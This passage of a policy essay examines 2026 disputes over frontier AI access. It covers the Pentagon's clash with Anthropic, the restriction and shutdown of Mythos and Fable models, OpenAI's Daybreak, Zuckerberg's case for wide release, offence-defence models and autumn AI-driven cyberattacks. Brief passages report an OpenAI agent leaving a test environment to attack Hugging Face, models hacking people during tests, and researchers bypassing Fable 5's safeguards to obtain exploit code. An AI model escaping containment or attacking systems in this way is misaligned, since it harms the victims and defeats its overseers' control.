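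The two restrictions cover work that people have traditionally been able to refuse. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and an analyst can tell a journalist about illegal surveillance. If AI takes over both jobs, the supplier may be one of the few parties still able to refuse. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that statement does not bind a later defence secretary.

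The government's case also has merit. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither chose Amodei. A company that can forbid two uses most people find alarming could later forbid a use most people want. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk in itself. This resembles the worry about hidden loyalties, except that the possible plotter is the supplier rather than the president.

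American courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August the California court ruled against the measures before it. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and called the official record behind the measures "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk.

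Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This matters for the company's role as a check, because other suppliers may also refuse if they would lose only the sale. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, and few companies would risk that over a principle. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three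 major cases since 2018.

Competition may have limited Anthropic's veto more than the courts did. Hours after the Pentagon turned against the company, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of American citizens. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, its refusal could have kept such AI out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But it could also have demanded something in return, and the government would have had a stronger reason to seize the model. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, protects a government from a disloyal company, but also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses to help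 the government abuse its power.

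## What happened when access to the strongest hacking models was restricted in 2026?

Besides the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the American military could use Claude, the government and the company clashed in the summer of 2026 over who else could use Anthropic's best hacking models. This second dispute grew out of Anthropic's decision on 7 April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

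Accounts differ on how many organisations took part, mostly because they count different groups at different dates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other 11 include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so just over 50 outside organisations had the model at the start. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more, in over 15 countries. That makes roughly 200, though the newcomers had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

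### What the model could do

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was better at both than all but the most skilled people. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

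*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, examines the two abilities separately. It combines about 15 tests of hacking, most of which involve building exploits. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen little difference between the two models were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

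There is less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million worth of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

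Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in searching for flaws may have been mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

If Epoch AI is right, lack of access to the model hindered attackers more than defenders. A company could find many of its own flaws with models already on sale, but a criminal would have found it much harder to turn those flaws into working attacks. This strengthens the case for restricting Mythos Preview, though companies without it also had more false alarms to check.

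### A second supplier

OpenAI announced a comparable programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, the programme had three tiers. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified defenders could use it through a trusted-access scheme, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused fewer requests.

OpenAI wrote in *Daybreak*, published on 22 June 2026, that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It still limited the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, but it let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products. Those companies' customers could then benefit from the model without prompting it directly. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI was also wary of exercising too much central control over which industries could take part.

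An organisation that Anthropic turned away could now apply to OpenAI, which should have weakened each company's power over applicants. But Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in both programmes. Both suppliers were also subject to the American government, so having a second one offered little protection against its decisions.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before their release. A week later Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that passed questions on subjects such as hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

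On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

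The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the order cut America's allies off from a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no specific details of the threat.

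*The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a second reported reason for the order: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. If so, Anthropic's own restrictions had already partly failed.

The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security, and foreign governments also had to guess.

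The order also applied export law more broadly than before. The Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner who uses software over the internet is not receiving an export, as long as the underlying code and technology stay where they are. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the June order treated such use as an export, whichever country the user came from. By the same reasoning, the government could restrict foreigners' access to many other online services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

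### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5.

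Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers early access to major new models, help from its staff, and a share of its computing power. Some of these commitments extended work the company was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the order forced it to concede.

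OpenAI agreed to a request, rather than an order, to restrict GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to partners the government had approved, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in a loose sense, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), both companies wanted a formal process instead of decisions about one model at a time.

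### Who chose the users?

By mid-July the White House may have been routinely selecting users. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, cites two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, and one of its officials denied that it approved releases.

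The report is plausible because the government had approved particular users for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 only three weeks earlier. It is less certain whether this became a standing rule, because the rules are secret. In early August the leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government reviews, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders could not find out which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

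CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

The order of 12 June revealed that the government shared control of Mythos with Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse to let an organisation use the model, but the government could also stop Anthropic from giving one access. The government still could not make the model work for a foreign ally without Anthropic's help.

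Access had widened again by December 2026. Anthropic had replaced Glasswing's invitations with a verification programme that any security team could apply to, and had opened a similar one for life scientists. Organisations that pass these checks can use the newest model in the series, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. The price per million tokens (fragments of text) read has also fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview, once a partner had used up its free credits, to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

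| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos model | Who could use the public version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Just over 50 outside organisations | No public version |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | No public version |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Customers worldwide |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | American organisations with government approval | No customers |
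| 1 July | American organisations with government approval | Customers worldwide |
| December | Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks | Customers worldwide |

### What allies said and what they did

The shutdown alarmed politicians in allied countries, Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now as essential as electricity, and that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

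Many of them called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under their own countries' control. But Europe was already trying to reduce its dependence before the shutdown. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the European Union's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract about €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. The order probably made these plans more popular.

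Allied governments were still signing up for American models. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview by 2 June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 22 June OpenAI announced that over the previous month it had set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

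Some of these partnerships may predate the order, but Canada was warning about dependence on American AI and arranging to use more of it within the same few weeks. These actions are consistent, because a government that expects AI-assisted attacks this year cannot wait for a domestic model that may take several years to build. It may want American AI now and a domestic model later.

Two days before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies had clamoured for Mythos, though at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it. She cited Politico's view that Trump had "unusual leverage" because the United States decided which allies got the best AI, but she expected little official mention of the subject at the summit. Her article shows that allies wanted access badly enough to make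 a threat to withhold it credible, but it does not report that Trump made such a threat.

### The prediction that customers would turn to China

Several American critics thought the order would help Chinese developers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted that countries worried about losing American AI would probably turn to Chinese models. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argued that the order undermined the administration's drive to export American AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, also warned that restricting access departed from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

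The prediction is reasonable, because a foreign company can download an open-weight Chinese model and keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington later decides, whereas the June shutdown took away Fable 5 within hours. But the Stimson Center doesn't say how many customers switched because of the order, and it notes that developing countries were already adopting Chinese open models widely, partly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. If Chinese models have gained customers since June, price and quality could explain much of the change.

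It is just as hard to show that the restrictions spurred Chinese developers on. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, too soon for the June order to have prompted it, and K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Mythos 5 in British tests, built on K3. Chinese companies already had strong commercial reasons to catch up. In another forecast, made within hours of the shutdown, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, Kahn reports.

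### What the head start achieved

Glasswing's partners found and fixed many flaws. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

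Fixing the flaws was much slower. In May, Coopersmith (2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) passed on Anthropic's running totals to a mailing list for security specialists. The security company VulnCheck examined the totals again five months into the project.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model had reported | 23,019 | 26,153 |
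| Flaws that had reached the software's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Flaws that maintainers were known to have fixed | 97 | 202 |

By May, maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws they knew about, and several months later the figure was 8%. Anthropic gave three explanations for the low figure in May. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and that period had barely begun. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Finally, many maintainers were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

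The 90-day period cannot explain the later figure, because it had ended for everything in the May count. Unannounced repairs may explain some of the gap, but the shortage of people to check and fix flaws looks like the main problem. Schneier found something "fishy" in Anthropic's data and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them while the flaws are unrepaired, but withholding them makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

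Attackers with an equivalent model can still find any flaw that hasn't been repaired, and an equivalent open-weight model arrived about seven months after Mythos Preview. The head start therefore helped organisations that could repair their own software quickly, such as Mozilla, much more than it helped a volunteer with hundreds of reports waiting. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund of credits to help with open-source repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

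These figures also can't show how much of the benefit came from restriction. Mozilla could have found its 271 flaws even if everyone had had the model. Restriction helped by keeping the model from attackers in the meantime, and nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

### Defenders left out

The restriction also kept Mythos Preview from many people who would have used it for defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access to.

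How much companies outside Glasswing lost is harder to say. Weaker public models could already find many flaws, and companies used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks. These companies were faster than open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that a company outside Glasswing could do useful work without Mythos, but also that it might have acted on Mythos's findings faster than the volunteers whose projects Anthropic was scanning.

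The June order temporarily cut off the defenders who had been given access. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon official, argues that it risked wasting a brief opportunity to secure American networks. American partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June lost two weeks of a head start of about seven months, which is a minor setback. Foreign partners waited longer. Ferren also thinks the order damaged allies' trust in American AI. Statements by Carney and others support this, though nobody has shown that any ally stopped using American models as a result.

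### Did anyone use access for coercion?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government are not publicly known to have used access to these models to extract a concession from a foreign country. In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted in May that Washington eventually would, because the Trump administration often links unrelated disputes, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence during trade talks. He also expected access to stay scarce because running the best models takes a lot of computer chips. He suggested that allies offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, and cut off the power if a company broke its promise.

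The clearest use of pressure was inside the United States. The government took two products away from Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. The order against Anthropic ended a few days later, after the company made commitments. In both cases the government relied on its ordinary legal power over companies in its territory, which didn't require it to have a hacking model that its opponent lacked. It may have acted purely for safety.

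Secret uses would be harder to detect. Stanciuc reports that American agencies, including the NSA, were testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as defence, and spying doesn't require making a demand that would reveal it.

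## Does giving everyone the capability restore the balance?

The restrictions on Mythos left most of the world's defenders without the best tools and let Anthropic and the American government decide who got them. Mark Zuckerberg wants to avoid this by giving nearly everyone superintelligence. In an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026, he argues that a capability that would let its sole holder dominate everyone else would make society safer if everyone had it.

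### Zuckerberg's case for wide release

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. The only person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses, and systems would become more secure than they are today.

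In both the lawyer and hacker examples, the power to dominate depends entirely on being more capable than others, but the capability keeps some value even when everyone has it. The lawyer example is more convincing because two equally good lawyers argue before a judge, under rules that limit what either can do. Hackers don't have to answer to a judge, and the attacker chooses the target and when to attack.

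The balance Zuckerberg proposes is less equal than those in his examples, because it depends on some people staying stronger than others. He wants AI companies to give the American government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems, before the public gets the finished models. He accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced AI. He also writes that the people who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources than the criminals, including, he expects, more computing power and sometimes better models.

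Computing power also limits how equal people with the same model can be. Meta plans to offer free versions and to auction extra computing power to those who want more. A company that could pay for 10,000 copies of the superintelligent lawyer might still overwhelm someone with one free copy. Zuckerberg also warns that an AI that learned to get 100 times as much out of each computer could outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's machines. He therefore wants Meta and other companies to reserve most of their computing power for goals that people choose. His plan relies on a promise about how companies will behave as well as on the release of models.

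Zuckerberg treats biology separately. The abilities that help scientists design drugs could also help someone design a poison or a disease. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. But he says there are few precedents, and he wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models. He also wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster.

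### Replies from people with interests of their own

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compares the plan to giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he doubts that so many players would settle into a stable balance, since Cold War strategists spent careers looking for one between just two superpowers. Even if a balance exists, he thinks the world could suffer terrible damage before reaching it. He also argues that wide release and authoritarian control aren't the only options, because elected governments could regulate access.

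Wroe thinks the exception for biology undermines Zuckerberg's argument. He asks why we should trust the principle with hacking if the most dangerous use needs separate treatment. Zuckerberg could reply that people can repair software much more easily than they can protect themselves from a new disease. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that safety depends on how easy defence is, and that giving everyone the same tools is not enough.

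The technology journalist Casey Newton makes a different objection in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He thinks Zuckerberg should worry about whether anyone can control superintelligence, rather than about who will have it. Newton also says Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic. He compares AI to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where one family's near-monopoly keeps a brutal peace until the family splits and fights a ruinous civil war. The plot illustrates the case for monopoly but isn't evidence for it. Newton doesn't want a monopoly either, and calls concentrated AI power terrifying.

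Newton's reasons for caution include reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models had hacked people and organisations during tests. Zuckerberg is more hopeful, citing a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the company used widely available open models to repair its weaknesses. The same issue of Platformer separately reports that an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face when it should have stayed inside a test environment. If this is the incident Zuckerberg means, it supports both men, because OpenAI lost control of its own agent and open models helped Hugging Face.

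All of them have interests at stake. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, add that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it may gain if their best models become less exclusive. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, which would let Meta learn from those models. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which sells restricted models. Wroe's institute gets part of its money from the Australian government, and he wants governments to do more.

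Support for open-source AI from a group that dislikes Meta is harder to explain by self-interest. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has tried to destroy Meta's business of collecting personal data, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open-source AI. But its lawyer Matt Lane told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. He wants many competing developers.

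### Do equal tools favour the defender?

Zuckerberg's argument about hacking rests on the unstated premise that defenders do better than attackers when both have the same tools. The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how this balance changes as both sides invest more in a contest. For software flaws, their simple model predicts that attackers gain first and defenders later.

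Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 20 of them at random. The defender will have found and repaired about 4 of the attacker's 20, so the attacker has 16 left to use. If better tools let each side find 40, the attacker has 24 left. The number left peaks at 25, when each side finds half of the flaws. After that it falls, because the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and it reaches zero when both sides find all 100.

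If a program has N flaws and each side finds x of them, the attacker is left with x(1 − x/N) flaws that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. AI might make this overlap more common, but nobody has measured it well. New code helps the attacker, because defenders must find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add more.

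Another assumption in the model is that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a fraction r of them in time, the attacker is left with x(1 − rx/N) flaws. The table uses values of 100%, 50% and 8% for r. The 8% is roughly the share of flaws reported to open-source maintainers that they had publicly fixed five months into Project Glasswing.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 8% |
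|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 40 | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| 60 | 24 | 42 | 57 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 92 |

Under these assumptions, better search tools eventually help defenders only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. Otherwise the attacker keeps gaining, even when both sides can find every flaw. AI may also speed up repairs. If it does, Zuckerberg could be right in the long run to expect superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would mean removing flaws before anyone could use them.

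Other contests may never turn in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 90% of the time, an average of one missile hits the ship when both sides fire 10, and a hundred hit when both fire 1,000. The defender would need enough interceptors to block every possible path to the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could fire so many without the interceptors getting in each other's way.

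### What nobody can patch quickly

Finding more flaws in a machine helps attackers much more than its owner when the flaws are hard to fix. A web browser can update itself on millions of computers overnight, but a hospital scanner or factory controller may run software that its maker no longer supports, and its owner may be unable to switch it off for repairs. The owner can then do little except disconnect the machine or limit what can reach it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that, by 2027, AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lacked the latest fixes.

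Even publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. This puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger than before. WannaCry, for example, spread two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. AI can shorten the time an attacker needs to turn a fix into an attack, so organisations that are slow to install fixes could be harmed by the same tools that protect faster ones.

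Diseases are even harder to defend against this way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. In their model, a flaw that both sides know about is useless to the attacker once the defender has repaired it, but knowing a virus's genome doesn't protect people until they have a vaccine. The American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome in January 2020. Regulators didn't authorise it until December, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Even though AI could shorten the design stage to minutes, most of the delay would remain.

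Zuckerberg's exception for biology is therefore sensible, but the same reason applies to the scanner and the factory controller, which nobody can repair overnight either.

### Would more holders deter one another?

Wide release might still keep the peace if people were too afraid of retaliation to attack. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a similar debate about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz argued that a gradual increase in the number of nuclear states would make war less likely, and Sagan argued that it would make disaster more likely.

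Waltz's case rests on how obvious the consequences of nuclear war are. Leaders often misjudge who would win an ordinary war, but any leader can see what a few nuclear bombs would do to their cities. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive one. Leaders don't have to be wise or kind for this to work, as long as they want to keep their country.

Sagan replied that the military organisations that handle the weapons have their own habits and interests. Officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do. Military organisations may also fail to protect their weapons from a first strike unless someone makes them, and accidents happen even in careful organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence during the Cuban missile crisis. The guard's alarm set off the wrong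 signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir that killed hundreds of soldiers on each side. Waltz could point out that the war stayed small, and Sagan could answer that Pakistan's army started the war partly because it thought the bomb would protect Pakistan from a full Indian response. The case supports each of them on his main point, since nuclear weapons seem to have limited the war without preventing it.

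*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they must then spend heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and less damaging. If the model is right, a capability that moves two states from easy defence towards the middle range could do great harm even if it never makes attack easy.

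None of this supports giving a dangerous capability to everyone. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and only to states, which have cities and governments that an enemy can threaten, unlike an anonymous hacker. Suppose a criminal values the gain from an attack at 100 and the harm from being punished at 1,000. The threat of punishment would deter them only if they thought the chance of being caught was above 10%. If they put the chance at 1%, the punishment would have to be more than ten times as bad.

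No threat of punishment will stop people who do not care what happens to them. If only one person in a million were like this and also willing to do serious harm, there would be about 8,300 of them in the world. Society could probably survive 8,300 determined hackers, because their attacks would mostly do limited damage, but it might not survive one person who could design and release a pandemic virus.

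However, larger attacks may be harder to carry out anonymously, a suggestion Garfinkel and Dafoe credit to Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology. A large operation leaves more evidence, and its victims have more reason to investigate. Deterrence may therefore work better against a hacker who shuts down a national power grid than against one who steals a thousand passwords.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

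The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-driven attacks from September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned of attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in with little human help. The agency attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

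This supports Wroe's fear that attackers would benefit quickly from wide release. But criminals can also use closed models through stolen or resold access, so the rise is partly a failure of restriction. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in British tests, only in early November. The rise had begun two months earlier, so weaker models must have been enough to cause it.

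The attackers didn't need exceptional skill. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they used were new, and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In minutes, an AI agent could find a forgotten password or an unprotected entry point that people had overlooked for years. The victims could have used the same open models to find these weaknesses themselves, but many evidently had not. David Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

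One of these frameworks, Artex, shows how hard it is to reverse a wide release. Its developers made it to help companies test their own security. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but by 24 November a search had found 8,427 installations visible on the internet. Of these, 90% had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

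Japan has more precise figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives monthly totals for cyberattacks, excluding financial and telecommunications firms. The April to June figure is the total of 2,094 in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) minus the totals for the later months.

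| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 6 |
| July | 212 | 7 |
| August | 235 | 8 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 52 |

The number of reports per day rose about fivefold between September and the first half of October. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, but it does not say how many or how anyone established this. It also says that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many companies. If each company files a report, a few successful attacks could account for much of the October jump. The commission also counts breaches by when companies discovered and reported them, so some of the attacks may have happened earlier.

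On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, with targets including governments, police forces and other critical services. The warning shows that the problem is international, but not how large it is, because the FBI gave no number of attacks and named no victims. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI also identified no attackers and announced no arrests. Investigations take time, but two months into the campaigns the attackers had little visible reason to fear punishment.

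All this evidence fits the prediction that attackers gain first, but it can't show whether defenders will gain later. Breach statistics count successful attacks and miss those that failed because someone had used AI to fix a weakness. Such fixes would support wide release only if the defenders had used a model that anyone could get. Mozilla had special access to Mythos Preview, so its fixes are better evidence for giving defenders a head start. A good test of wide release would compare break-ins at organisations that install fixes quickly with break-ins at those that install them slowly, before and after a strong model's weights are released. If Zuckerberg is right, the fast organisations should become safer than they were before the release.

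### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can avoid both permanent restriction and immediate release by giving defenders a model first and releasing it to everyone later. This approach aims to keep the tools from attackers until the period when they would gain most from them has passed. Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models with the government would do something similar for a shorter time. Wroe thinks defenders can keep pace if developers deploy AI cautiously.

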